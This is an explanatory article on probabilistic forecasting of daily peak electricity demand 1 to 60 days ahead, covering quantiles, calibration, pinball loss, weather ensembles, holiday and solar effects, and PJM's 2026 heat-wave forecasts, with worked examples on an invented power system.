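# Probabilistic forecasting of daily peak electricity demand, 1 to 60 days ahead

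## Daily peak demand and the decisions that depend on it

The daily peak is the highest demand for electricity that a power system meets in a calendar day. For a large region, it is tens of thousands of megawatts (MW). System operators, which keep generation and consumption in balance, forecast each coming day's peak so that enough power plants will be ready. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the whole range of values the peak might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives one number. Operators and utilities need that range because they have to prepare for a peak higher than the one they expect, but preparing for too high a peak wastes fuel and delays necessary plant repairs.

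The lead time is the number of days between issuing a forecast and the day it covers. Lead times of 1 to 60 days matter for deciding which generating units to start and which may go out of service for maintenance.

Both decisions are hard because a grid stores almost no energy, so generation must match consumption second by second. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators lose kinetic energy and slow down, which lowers the grid's frequency. Plants on standby then raise their output within seconds or minutes. If they cannot make up the difference, the operator has to disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs help, but they have to charge beforehand and can run empty. Capacity that covers the daily peak will usually cover the other hours too. The main exception is on grids with many solar farms, where the hour with the least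 spare capacity may come after sunset, when demand has passed its peak but net load (demand minus wind and solar generation) has not.

### How the measured peak depends on the definition

Demand changes from second to second, so the value of a peak depends on the interval over which demand is averaged. New York's grid operator, NYISO, defines peak demand as average total demand over a one-hour period (NYISO, 2026). The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses half-hour averages, according to its *Operational demand data*. California ISO, which operates the grid in most of that state, lists its yearly peaks as instantaneous values. Longer averaging intervals give lower peaks. If demand averages 40,400 MW in one half-hour and 39,800 MW in the next, the hourly average is 40,100 MW.

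Published figures for the same daily peak can differ by hundreds of megawatts. For 6 September 2022, the highest day in its list of peaks, California ISO reports 52,061 MW at 16:57. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports 51,426 MW at 16:55. The 635 MW difference is roughly the capacity of a mid-sized gas plant, and a forecast could look good or poor depending on which figure it is compared with.

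Rooftop solar makes a larger difference. Panels on a customer's roof are behind the meter, so the operator sees only that the building draws less from the grid. On 24 June 2025, New England's demand peaked at 26,024 MW between 6 and 7 p.m., according to ISO New England's *Grid remains reliable as June heat wave brings highest peak* (2025). ISO New England estimates that without customers' panels, demand would have peaked at 28,461 MW at about 3:40 p.m. In New York that day, small-scale solar delayed the peak by three hours, and NYISO estimates that the peak would have been 33,410 MW without it.

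AEMO's "operational demand" excludes demand met by rooftop solar, while its "underlying demand" includes it. Large wind and solar farms count as supply, so their output does not reduce operational demand. Operational demand is the relevant figure for deciding which power plants to start, because those plants will have to meet it. Underlying demand can be easier to model because it separates the effect of heat on electricity use from the effect of cloud on rooftop solar output.

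Demand response, in which customers cut their use when the grid is short of supply, raises a similar question. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, had a very hot day on 2 July 2026. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) gives a preliminary instantaneous peak of 162,713 MW and a preliminary "unrestricted" peak of 168,158 MW, which adds demand response to the measured load (Micek, 2026). The unrestricted peak exceeded PJM's 2006 record of 165,563 MW, but the measured peak did not.

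Operators also revise their data. ISO New England's *Summer 2025 recap* (2025) puts the peak of 24 June 2025 at 26,586 MW, between 5 and 6 p.m., which is 562 MW higher and an hour earlier than the first count. Anyone who checks a forecast against an outcome has to settle which peak figure to use first, or the measured error will partly reflect differences in how the peak was recorded.

### Starting plants and releasing them for maintenance

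System operators publish demand forecasts, and utilities, plant owners and traders run their own. Much of the work is automatic. In Australia, a computer system produces new forecasts every half-hour for up to seven days ahead, according to AEMO's *Load forecasting in pre-dispatch and STPASA*. Its inputs include past and current metered demand, temperature and humidity forecasts, expected rooftop solar output and the type of day, such as a weekend or school holiday.

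The first use of such a forecast is unit commitment, the decision about which generating units to switch on and when. A large coal or nuclear unit has to heat a large mass of water and metal before it can generate, which takes many hours from cold and sometimes days. Once on, it has to stay on for a minimum time, and every start uses fuel. Operators therefore settle most of the schedule the day before, and earlier for the slowest units. They also hold reserve, which is spare capacity beyond the expected need, in case the peak is higher or a unit breaks down.

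Maintenance has to be planned further ahead. An overhaul can take a generating unit out of service for weeks, and the owner has to book crews and parts in advance, so someone must judge in early September whether the system can do without the unit in October. In Australia's main electricity market, the owners choose the dates, and the operator tells them when capacity is likely to be plentiful or scarce. It does this through its medium-term projected assessment of system adequacy (MT PASA), which regularly compares forecast demand with the capacity that owners expect to have available. *Improved transparency and extending duration of MT PASA* (2019), published by the AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, describes informing owners in this way as the assessment's primary objective.

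A decision to release a plant is slow to undo. In examples from AEMO's *Medium Term PASA Process Description*, a unit that its owner has left idle for economic reasons might return at three days' notice, and a mothballed one at six months' notice. A unit in the middle of an overhaul might return at only half its capacity, or not at all. Under AEMO's *Short Term PASA Procedures* (2025), owners state how many hours of notice they would need to bring back withheld capacity. The operator disregards anything above 168 hours (seven days) when it makes short-term decisions.

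The heat wave of 2026 shows how a forecast can inform maintenance decisions. PJM called for plants to return from maintenance on 25 June, a week before the worst day. At 5 a.m. on 26 June, it expected peaks of 141,807 MW on 29 June, 150,188 MW on 30 June, 157,827 MW on 1 July and 160,892 MW on 2 July (American Public Power Association, 2026). The forecast for 2 July, made six days ahead, was about 1% below the instantaneous peak of 162,713 MW and about 4% below the unrestricted peak.

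At the evening peak on 24 June 2025, about 2,550 MW of New England's generating capability was unavailable, and ISO New England had to call on its reserves and cut exports to neighbouring regions. The region fell short of its required reserve for more than three hours. No customer lost power, but the shortage triggered about $97.1 million in charges under the market's performance rules, according to ISO New England. ISO New England's *New England power system prepared for summer heat* lists deferring scheduled maintenance as one of the tools for such days. Deferral works only if the warning comes before the maintenance starts.

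### Three ranges of lead time

Researchers have long sorted demand forecasts by their use. *Forecasting the load of electrical power systems in mid- and long-term horizons* (Khuntia, Rueda and van der Meijden, 2016) assigns forecasts up to about a week ahead to unit commitment and forecasts from a month to a year or two ahead to maintenance scheduling. This scheme has no clear place for the second, third and fourth weeks, although many maintenance decisions fall in that period. Khuntia and colleagues also wrote that dozens of papers on the short term came out every year for each one on the longer horizons.

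A division by the information available to the forecaster covers the whole span from 1 to 60 days:

- **Short range, 1 to 3 days.** The forecaster has detailed weather forecasts for each hour, metered demand from the hours just past, and the calendar. Most of the uncertainty comes from modest errors in temperature, humidity and cloud, and from the behaviour of consumers.
- **Medium range, 4 to 14 days.** Weather forecasts still carry information, but less with each further day. Forecasters use weather ensembles, which are sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions or models. Where the members of an ensemble disagree, the range of possible peaks is wide.
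- **Extended range, 15 to 60 days.** Nobody can tell which particular day will be hot. The forecaster falls back on climatology, the distribution of past weather or demand for the same time of year, together with the calendar and the growth of demand. Long-range weather forecasts sometimes add a weak indication that a week will be warmer or colder than usual.

Each operator sets these boundaries by its own convention. In Australia, the boundary is about a week ahead. Forecasts up to that point use predicted weather, while the medium-term outlook, which starts on the Sunday after publication, uses demand cases that AEMO builds from the weather patterns of at least eight past years. A good ensemble forecast for day 10 could therefore improve on the outlook's assumptions about that day, but the size of the improvement would need to be tested at each lead time.

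### Quantiles and probabilities of exceedance

On the morning of 30 June 2026, ISO New England's *Hot weather updates* (2026) gave a forecast peak of 25,850 MW for 2 July. The actual peak was 25,351 MW, so the forecast was 499 MW, or 2%, too high. An error of that size is ordinary. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) puts PJM's average forecast error for June 2026 at 2.09% for peaks and 1.63% for all hours. On a peak of 160,000 MW, 2.09% is more than 3,300 MW, or the output of about three large nuclear reactors. Operators could not tell from the single figure of 25,850 MW whether a peak of 26,500 MW was very unlikely or fairly likely, and they would need to know that to decide whether to use one more plant.

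A predictive distribution is the full set of probabilities that a forecast assigns to the possible values of the daily peak. F(x) is the probability that the peak is at most x. The quantile at level t is the value q for which F(q) = t, so the peak stays at or below q with probability t. The 0.5 quantile is the median. The probability of exceedance (POE) of a value x is 1 − F(x), the chance that the peak is higher than x. The 10% POE peak is therefore the 0.9 quantile. Power engineers tend to use the term POE, while statisticians tend to use quantiles.

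AEMO publishes three points on its forecast distribution for the coming week, the 10%, 50% and 90% POE values. For the medium-term outlook, the market's rules require a 10% POE daily peak and the "most probable" daily peak. The most probable value is strictly the mode, where the distribution is highest, but AEMO reports the 50% POE value, which is the median. The two differ if the distribution is skewed, but AEMO assumes that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, which would make them equal.

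A probability of exceedance (POE) only has meaning for a stated period, and the term is often used loosely. AEMO describes a 10% POE forecast as a peak that demand will exceed once in 10 years, which fits the highest peak of a year. But actual demand should exceed a 10% POE *daily* peak on about one day in ten, or about six times in 60 days. Seasonal planning uses the yearly sense. ReliabilityFirst (2026), which oversees grid reliability in the Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic states, compares PJM's record of July 2026 with a "90/10" forecast of 169,126 MW, a level that the summer's highest peak had a 10% chance of exceeding. The 10% POE peak for an ordinary Tuesday in June would be far lower.

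### Calibration, sharpness and the pinball loss

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster issues a 0.9 quantile on each of 200 days. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the peak will stay at or below the quantile on about 180 of those days. If it does so on only 150, the quantiles were too low, and an operator who relied on them faced a 25% risk of a higher peak while believing the risk was 10%. A single day can't show whether the forecasts are calibrated, because the peak should exceed a well-calibrated 0.9 quantile on about one day in ten.

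Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distribution, measured for example by the distance in MW between its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Climatology can be well calibrated if the forecaster corrects for growth in demand, but it is wide because it gives a cool, rainy July day the same spread as a day in a heat wave. A forecast that uses tomorrow's predicted weather can be just as well calibrated and much narrower. Sharpness is useful only if the forecast is also calibrated. A distribution 100 MW wide is very sharp, but it would mislead planners if the peak fell outside it on most days.

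The pinball loss measures the error of a single quantile forecast in a way that rewards both qualities. For quantile level t, forecast q and outcome y, it is

- t(y − q) if y is at least q,
- (1 − t)(q − y) otherwise.

Suppose the forecast 0.9 quantile is 41,000 MW. If the peak is 42,000 MW, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. If the peak is 40,000 MW, the loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Both misses are 1,000 MW, but the loss is nine times as large when the peak is above the quantile. For the median, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

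These weights make the true quantile the best answer on average. Suppose the forecaster raises q by a small amount d. On days when the peak is above q, which have probability 1 − F(q), the loss falls by t × d. On the other days, which have probability F(q), it rises by (1 − t) × d. The average change is

d × [(1 − t)F(q) − t(1 − F(q))] = d × [F(q) − t].

A higher forecast lowers the average loss while F(q) is less than t and raises it once F(q) is greater than t. The average loss is therefore smallest where F(q) = t, which is the definition of the quantile.

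Suppose the peak is 40,000 MW on eight days out of ten and 42,000 MW on the other two. A forecaster who gives 41,000 MW as the 0.9 quantile every day has an average quantile loss of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 260. The peak exceeds that forecast on one day in five, twice as often as it should. Raising the forecast to 42,000 MW reduces the average loss to 160, but raising it to 43,000 MW increases the loss to 260 again because the peak never exceeds 42,000 MW. The quantile an operator should plan for depends on the cost of a shortage relative to that of an idle plant, not on this loss. There are other scores for judging a whole distribution at once.

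### An invented power system for the examples

The worked examples in later sections use an invented power system with a median daily peak of 40,000 MW. On hot days, its demand rises by 500 MW for each additional degree Celsius. Both figures are made up and rounded to keep the arithmetic easy.

These invented figures are still realistic in size. The system would be somewhat larger than New York's, for which NYISO forecast a peak of 32,410 MW on 2 July 2026, and about a quarter the size of PJM's. Khuntia and colleagues cite a rise of about 1,800 MW in French demand for each degree of cooling in winter. The invented 500 MW per degree is 1.25% of the median peak. If the forecast for a hot day has a median of 40,000 MW and the day turns out 2 °C hotter than expected, with everything else as forecast, the peak will be 41,000 MW, which is the 0.9 quantile in the pinball example. If the day is 4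 °C hotter, the peak will be 42,000 MW and the pinball loss for that quantile will be 900.

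## Weather, calendar and growth: where the uncertainty comes from

A demand model turns what a forecaster knows about a coming day into an estimate of its peak. Many models add up separate parts:

peak = level + calendar effect + temperature effect + stored-heat effect − rooftop solar + error.

The level reflects how many customers the system has and how much they use in ordinary conditions, and it changes slowly. The error covers whatever the other parts leave out, such as a steelworks shutting for a day. A forecaster knows the calendar exactly, the level fairly well, and the weather only for the next week or two. So most of the spread in a forecast for day 30 comes from the weather.

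*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) presents a model for 24 European countries. A generalized additive model is a sum of smooth curves, one for each input or pair of inputs, whose shapes are estimated from past data. Zimmermann and Ziel fitted the model to four years of data at a time and forecast the following 52 weeks. It predicts a single value for each hour's demand rather than a distribution for the daily peak, but a probabilistic model of the peak needs much the same inputs.

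### The U-shaped response to temperature

Demand is lowest in mild weather. It rises in hot weather because of air conditioning and in cold weather because of electric heating, so a plot of demand against temperature is U-shaped. The steepness of each arm depends on the equipment people own. Many homes in France have electric heating, but few in Germany do. When Zimmermann and Ziel removed temperature from their model, its average error rose by 18% for France but only 5% for Germany.

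Degree days are the simplest way to model the U-shaped relationship between temperature and demand. Cooling degree days count how far the day's average temperature is above a base, such as 22 °C, and heating degree days count how far it is below another base, such as 15 °C. A day that averages 30 °C has eight cooling degree days and no heating degree days. The model fits a separate slope for each count, in MW per degree. An additive model instead fits the whole curve, without a base temperature chosen in advance.

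Forecasters also need a single temperature to represent all the cities in a region. Zimmermann and Ziel averaged the temperatures of the five most populous cities in each country, and they cite research that found no significant gain from more elaborate methods. PJM weights cities by their electricity use and combines temperature with humidity in an index, because air conditioners use more electricity when the air is humid.

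The heat wave of 2026 gives a rough idea of how steeply peak demand can rise with temperature in hot weather. Dajewski's figures show PJM's weighted temperature rising from 88 °F (31 °C) on 29 June to 97 °F (36 °C) on 2 July. Over the same days, the peak, with demand response added back, rose from 144,200 MW to about 168,300 MW. The increase was about 4,800 MW, or 3% of demand, per degree Celsius, more than twice the 1.25% of the invented system. Humidity and heat that had built up in buildings caused some of the rise, so the slope for temperature alone was probably lower.

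Demand may also level off at very high temperatures, because once every air conditioner is running without a break, more heat can't add much demand. Dajewski lists "possible saturation" among the challenges for PJM's load modelling after that week. The weighted temperature on 2 July was an all-time record, so there were no earlier days at that temperature to fit a model to.

### Heat stored in buildings

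Walls and floors take days to warm up, and they stay warm overnight. An air conditioner therefore uses more power on the third day of a heat wave than on the first, even if the afternoons are equally hot. A model can capture this with the temperatures of the previous few days, or with a smoothed temperature that follows the real one with a delay:

new smoothed value = old smoothed value + a × (current temperature − old smoothed value).

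Zimmermann and Ziel use two such series, updated every hour, with a = 1/24 and a = 1/336. The first has a memory of about a day and the second of about 14 days. If the temperature jumps by 10 °C and stays there, the first series rises by 6.4 °C after one day. After three days it has risen by 9.5 °C, and the second by only 1.9 °C.

Smoothing temperatures over several days also affects the uncertainty, because the demand forecast for day 5 then depends on the temperatures of days 1 to 4 as well. If a heat wave arrives two days late, the peak on day 5 will be lower than forecast even if the weather forecast gets that day's temperature right.

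### Weekdays and holidays

Offices and factories use less power at weekends, so every model has an input for the day of the week. Holiday dates are certain too, but the effect of a holiday is harder to estimate because a model fitted to four years of data has only four examples of each one. The uncertainty about that effect is almost as large one day ahead as 60 days ahead.

A holiday that always falls on the same weekday, such as Good Friday, has a fairly stable effect from year to year. One with a fixed date does not. In Germany, Labour Day on 1 May fell on a Sunday in 2016 and hardly lowered demand. Zimmermann and Ziel handle this by multiplying the effect of a fixed-date holiday by a factor between 0 and 1:

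factor = (usual demand on that weekday − usual Sunday demand) / (usual midweek demand − usual Sunday demand).

Suppose the invented system usually peaks at 40,000 MW midweek, 39,000 MW on Fridays, 36,000 MW on Saturdays and 35,000 MW on Sundays. The factor is then 0.8 for a Friday, 0.2 for a Saturday and 0 for a Sunday. If a midweek holiday lowers the peak by 5,000 MW, the same holiday on a Saturday lowers it by 1,000 MW. Zimmermann and Ziel model each holiday's effect from noon the day before until noon the day after, and treat 18 December to 6 January as a period with its own curve. Removing the holiday inputs raised their average error by 16% for Germany but only 1% for France, so the calendar matters more than the weather in Germany and less in France.

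During a heat wave in the PJM region, Wednesday 1 July and Friday 3 July 2026 had the same weighted temperature, 95 °F, and the same humidity index. Demand peaked at 161,600 MW on the Wednesday and 159,400 MW on the Friday, the day before Independence Day, although stored heat should have raised Friday's peak. Thunderstorms may explain part of the difference. Dajewski attributes the lower demand at the end of that week to the holiday weekend and to errors in the temperature forecast.

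### Rooftop solar

Forecasters deal with rooftop solar panels in one of two ways. They can model underlying demand and subtract a separate forecast of rooftop output, which is installed capacity multiplied by expected output per MW. This requires an estimate of past rooftop output, because few meters record it. Or they can model operational demand directly, with sunshine and installed capacity as inputs. They must then refit the model often, because capacity grows and the same cloud removes more MW of rooftop output each year.

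Errors in forecasting cloud and temperature are related, so a demand forecast has to model them together. Suppose a system has 4,000 MW of rooftop panels, which produce 1,600 MW under a clear sky at the hour of the peak and 400 MW under thick cloud. Unexpected thick cloud then adds 1,200 MW to operational demand. But cloud also cools the region, and if demand falls by 500 MW for each degree of cooling, a drop of 2.4 °C would cancel the increase. A forecaster who draws cloud from one weather scenario and temperature from another loses this offset and gets the wrong spread of demand.

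### Growth from data centres and other large users

Ordinary growth is small over 60 days. If the invented system grew by 3% a year, its peak would rise by about 200 MW in that time, and most of the rise would be predictable. Growth matters more because it can quickly make the model's training data out of date. DiGangi (2026), in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, reports that the weekly average of peak loads in Texas stayed above a record set in 2023 from late July to early September. A climatology built from past summers' demand would have been too low for weeks, but combining past weather with a current demand model would have avoided that problem.

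Large users add demand in steps rather than gradually. PJM (2026) compared these users' actual demand at the July 2025 peak with its long-term forecast for that year. They used about 8,200 MW against a forecast of 7,700 MW. Dominion's zone in Virginia, which accounted for about two thirds of the total, used 5,563 MW, 12% more than the forecast of 4,970 MW. An error of 600 MW in one zone is small compared with a weather error for all of PJM, but it has the same sign every day until someone corrects the forecast's level.

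Operators therefore estimate the level of demand from recent data and carry it forward. For each week, Zimmermann and Ziel average their model's errors over weekday working hours, then smooth these averages and hold the last value constant. They also estimate a yearly pattern from the same errors and carry it forward. These two inputs improved the forecasts for Germany, but across all 24 countries the average error was about 4% lower without them. The study period included the pandemic lockdowns, when a sudden drop in demand looked like a lasting change in level. Such corrections are probably safer over 60 days than over the full year they tested, because demand has less time to return to its earlier level.

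Data centres can also leave the grid at short notice. *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department authorised PJM to order them onto their own backup generators during the July heat wave. PJM did not use this authority. If it had, metered demand would have fallen, and weather inputs would not have accounted for the drop.

### The weather input at each range

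In the short and medium range, the input to the demand forecast is a weather forecast for the particular day. A single detailed weather forecast may be enough to estimate the median peak on day 1, but forecasters need an ensemble to estimate the spread, and by day 7 they need one for almost any purpose.

Weather centres used to produce ensembles only by running physical simulations of the atmosphere many times. Machine-learned models can now produce them too. *GenCast* was trained on decades of past weather and generates each member one plausible atmospheric state at a time. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes it as the first machine-learned ensemble to do significantly better at high resolution than the leading physical one, run by the European weather centre ECMWF. The paper uses GenCast as the baseline for a newer model, FGN. GenCast forecasts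 up to 15 days ahead in 12-hour steps. The hottest hour of the afternoon can fall between two steps, so a demand forecaster has to estimate the weather in between.

Another approach is to combine existing weather forecasts. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, 2026) used forecasts from several weather providers to predict French national demand. The combination improved both the single-value and the probabilistic demand forecasts over those based on one provider. The gain was clearest in the extreme quantiles, because the demand model could widen its distribution on days when the providers disagreed. This is direct evidence that more varied weather input improves demand forecasts, whereas the evidence for machine-learned ensembles is stronger for weather than for demand.

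For weeks 3 to 6, the input is a subseasonal ensemble, which draws on slowly changing influences, such as ocean temperatures, that make some weeks more likely to be warm. According to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is that a model advances in many small steps, and slight errors in each step add up to large systematic errors after several weeks. The paper's machine-learned forecasts outperformed the best from weather centres and other competitors in a real-time competition. Even so, a subseasonal ensemble for week 5 is usually nearly as wide as climatology, with its centre shifted a little.

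From about day 43 to day 60, forecasters use climatology as the weather input. They apply the weather from each of many past years to the coming calendar, as the Texas operator does with 15 years. They can enlarge the sample by adding dates within about a week on either side of the target day. Taking 15 dates from each of 30 years gives 450 temperatures for one target day, but these are not 450 independent cases because neighbouring dates tend to have similar temperatures. Temperatures from older years also need to be adjusted for climate warming since then.

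Some operators use much less weather information than they could. APG's *Load Forecast* page lists the inputs that Austria's grid operator uses to forecast load a day, week, month and year ahead. All four forecasts use past load and the type of day, but only the day-ahead forecast also uses a temperature forecast. Omitting temperature is reasonable a month ahead, but at day 7 it leaves out information that an ensemble weather forecast still contains.

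Zimmermann and Ziel also do without weather forecasts, but they keep temperature in the model. They replace the forecast with the normal temperature for the hour and the time of year, plus the current departure from normal, which fades as the lead time grows. The average errors over the 52 weeks, in gigawatts (thousands of MW), were:

| Temperature input | France | Germany | Sum of 24 countries |
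|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44 | 2.44 | 18.18 |
| Average of past years | 4.01 | 2.39 | 17.55 |
| Average of past years, smoothed | 3.91 | 2.34 | 17.17 |
| Seasonal pattern plus fading departure | 3.76 | 2.32 | 16.77 |

Temperature helps even when the forecast contains little more than the season, which the model already has as an input. A likely reason is that temperature data lets the fitting separate the effect of unusual cold from the normal effect of winter. Without it, one very cold winter among the four used for training would raise the model's estimate of normal winter demand.

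The table also shows that this is a poor substitute for real weather information where demand is sensitive to temperature. The French operator's day-ahead forecasts had an average error of 0.95 GW, a quarter of the best figure in the table. For Austria, the corresponding errors were 0.33 GW for the day-ahead forecast and 0.38 GW for the additive model.

### From weather scenarios to a distribution of peaks

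To turn an ensemble into a set of peaks, forecasters usually treat each member, or each past weather year, as a complete scenario:

1. Correct the member for known bias, for example if the weather model runs 1 °C too cool in summer.
2. Calculate its smoothed temperatures from its own earlier days, so that a member with a long heat wave also has warm buildings.
3. Run its temperature, humidity and cloud through the demand model, with the weekday and holiday inputs of the target date.
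4. Add errors drawn at random from those the demand model made in the past when it had the correct weather.
5. Sort all the resulting peaks and read off the quantiles.

Fifty ensemble members with 20 random errors each give 1,000 simulated peaks, and the 900th lowest estimates the 0.9 quantile. Forecasters sometimes leave out the random errors. The distribution then covers only the weather uncertainty and is too narrow, especially at short range, where weather accounts for less of the total uncertainty.

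Averaging the ensemble members first and running the model once, on the mean temperature, distorts the forecast more. It gives only one peak, so the spread from the weather disappears. It also gives the wrong centre wherever demand responds nonlinearly to temperature. Suppose the invented system's demand is flat up to 22 °C and rises by 500 MW per degree above that, and five members forecast 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 °C. The mean is 22 °C, so the model adds nothing for cooling. Running the model on each member adds 0, 0, 0, 1,000 and 2,000 MW. The average is 600 MW, so averaging the temperatures first understates the expected peak by that amount.

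Using the mean temperature understates the expected peak wherever the demand curve bends upwards, as it does at the bottom of the U. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of f(T) is at least f of the average T for any such curve f. The two are equal along a straight arm, and the mean temperature overstates the expected peak where saturation bends the curve downwards. The bias is therefore largest in spring and autumn, when a day may or may not need air conditioning and when owners schedule most maintenance.

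In *Probabilistic Load Forecasting for the City of Milan based on Subseasonal Predictions*, Bonanno and Collino (2025) compared two ways to use a subseasonal ensemble. Both methods used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with degree days and the week of the year as inputs. The researchers first removed the trend from the load data because demand in Milan fell to a lower level with the pandemic.

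One study fitted an "ensemble model" to observed temperature and load from 2013 to 2019, applied it to every member of the weather forecast ensemble for 2021 to 2023, and took the mean of the resulting loads as the final prediction. Its "quantile-based model" used quantiles of the forecast degree days as inputs, with a separate version for each lead time. Both models gave more reliable forecasts than climatology. Beyond the third forecast week, the quantile-based model did better, with distributions centred more closely on the observed load.

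This result makes sense because a model trained on observed weather responds to a forecast of +3 °C in week 5 as strongly as to a measured +3 °C. A model trained on forecasts at that lead time can learn that a predicted +3 °C is usually followed by something much closer to normal. But the Milan study covers one city and three test years, it forecasts daily load rather than the daily peak, and Bonanno and Collino's abstract gives the models' ranking but not the size of the difference. The study supports using subseasonal forecasts from week 3 onward, but not any particular estimate of their value.

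### How the error grows with lead time

For the invented system, the spread can be worked out by hand. Let the temperature error have a standard deviation of 1 °C on day 1, 2.5 °C on day 7 and 4 °C on day 30. Multiplying by 500 MW per degree gives the part of the peak error that comes from temperature. All other sources together have a standard deviation of 600 MW. If the two parts are independent, their variances add:

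total standard deviation = √[(500 × temperature error)² + 600²].

| Lead time | Temperature error | Part from temperature | Total standard deviation | Temperature's share of variance | 10% POE peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 °C | 500 MW | 780 MW | 41% | 41,000 MW |
| 7 days | 2.5 °C | 1,250 MW | 1,390 MW | 81% | 41,800 MW |
| 30 days | 4 °C | 2,000 MW | 2,090 MW | 92% | 42,700 MW |

The last column uses a normal distribution with the same median, 40,000 MW, in every row to isolate the effect of the spread. In practice the median would change too, because a forecaster can't tell 30 days ahead that a day will be hot.

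The split determines which improvements are worth funding. Halving the 600 MW error, for instance through better holiday inputs, narrows the distribution by 25% on day 1 and by 3% on day 30. Reducing the weather ensemble's temperature errors by 10% narrows it by 4% on day 1, 8% on day 7 and 9% on day 30. Gains from machine-learned weather models should therefore appear mainly after the first few days, provided the demand model is no worse than this one.

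The 1 °C temperature error for day 1 suits a large region, where errors in different cities partly cancel, but would be optimistic for one city. *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025), which studies demand in Zurich, reports an average absolute error of about 1.2 °C for temperature forecasts 24 hours ahead. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.5 °C, which would raise the day-1 total from 780 to 960 MW.

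The day-1 figure assumes that the sources of error are independent, which may not be true. If days hotter than forecast also tend to bring more demand from other sources, with a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to about 890 MW. If the correlation is −0.3, as might happen where hot days are also sunny and rooftop panels produce more, it falls to about 660 MW.

The linear response is a fair approximation on day 1, when the temperature stays within a few degrees of the forecast, but a poor one on day 30, when an error of two standard deviations is 8 °C. An error that large can turn a hot day into a mild one on the flat part of the curve, where demand stops falling, so the true distribution has a shorter lower tail than the normal one. The 600 MW would not stay constant either, because the level drifts as the lead time grows.

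### PJM's forecasts and outcomes in the summer of 2026

PJM's day-ahead forecasts of the peak had an average error of 1.77% in July 2026. Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in PJM's August *System Operations Report*, list seven days on which the error was above 3% and cite weather in explaining each one. The forecast was too low on four days that were hotter than expected. On one of these, 21 July, thunderstorms also made the peak come earlier. The forecast was too high on 4 July, when the west of the region was cooler and rainier than forecast, and on 15 and 16 July.

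Those last two days had an unusual cause, smoke from wildfires in Canada and Minnesota that settled over the region and blocked the sun. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that temperatures were 2 to 7 °F (about 1 to 4 °C) below the day-ahead forecast. The smoke also caused errors in the solar forecasts. The peak on 15 July was still 159,021 MW. A weather ensemble can include such an error only if the underlying model simulates the smoke. Otherwise, all the members will be too hot, and their close agreement will make the forecast seem more certain than it is.

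Forecast errors range more widely at longer lead times. The table compares actual peaks with the forecasts PJM issued on 26 June, as the American Public Power Association listed them, and on 28 August, in PJM's *Hot Weather Alert Issued for Aug. 31 Through Sept. 2* (2026).

| Day | Lead time | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | 3 days | 141,807 MW | 144,200 MW | −1.7% |
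| 30 June | 4 days | 150,188 MW | 149,700 MW | +0.3% |
| 1 July | 5 days | 157,827 MW | 161,600 MW | −2.3% |
| 2 July | 6 days | 160,892 MW | 168,158 MW | −4.3% |
| 1 September | 4 days | 153,599 MW | 152,518 MW | +0.7% |
| 2 September | 5 days | 155,821 MW | 141,533 MW | +10.1% |

The outcome for 2 July includes demand response. By that morning PJM expected demand to pass its record of 165,563 MW (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*), so it had raised its forecast by more than 4,600 MW in six days. The outcome for 1 September is the metered peak. PJM had called on demand response in parts of the region that day, so the forecast was probably closer to what demand would have been without it. Six days from two hot spells are far too few to measure accuracy at each lead time, which requires systematic tests over many forecasts.

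The peak on 2 September was 14,288 MW below forecast, which PJM (2026) attributed the next day to storms across the region. At the early July rate of 4,800 MW per degree, storms that left the region 3 °C cooler than expected would account for the whole error. Five days ahead, the realistic peaks for such a day may form two clusters, a high one if the storms miss and a low one if they arrive. A single figure or a normal curve around it cannot describe both clusters, but an ensemble can if some of its members include the storms and others do not.

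A second hot spell came two weeks later. The peak on 17 September was just under 127,000 MW, about 26,000 MW lower than on 1 September, yet PJM again had to call on demand response. In a review of both spells, PJM (2026) attributes this to outages, which had reached 37,916 MW, or 20.7% of capacity, by 18 September, compared with 15,502 MW on 31 August. After outages, PJM had roughly 145,000 MW of capacity left in the second spell and 168,000 MW in the first, before exports and reserves. Much of the increase in outages was seasonal maintenance. Owners book this weeks ahead, when the weather input for mid-September is still a subseasonal ensemble or climatology and a late hot spell is one of many scenarios.

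## From hourly forecasts to the distribution of the daily maximum

Some demand models forecast the daily peak directly, but most forecast every hour or half-hour, and the forecaster has to derive the peak from those forecasts. An hourly model is trained on 24 observations a day instead of one, and operators need its output anyway to schedule plants through the day. A direct model doesn't give the hour of the peak, but it does produce a distribution for the peak's size. Getting that distribution from hourly forecasts takes an extra step that is easy to get wrong.

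### Why the highest hourly median is too low

The median daily peak is usually higher than the highest hourly median, so the common shortcut of using the highest hourly forecast as the peak forecast usually gives too low a value. Suppose the median forecast is 40,000 MW for the hour starting at 6 p.m. and 39,900 MW for the hours on either side. The peak exceeds 40,000 MW whenever demand in the 6 p.m. hour does, which happens half the time. It also exceeds 40,000 MW on days when demand is below that level in the 6 p.m. hour but above it in a neighbouring hour. The chance of a peak above 40,000 MW is therefore more than 50%, so the median peak is above 40,000 MW.

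The same holds at every quantile level. If F_h is the forecast distribution for hour h, then

P(peak ≤ x) = P(demand ≤ x in every hour) ≤ the smallest F_h(x).

The two sides are equal only in special cases, for example if the same hour is always the highest.

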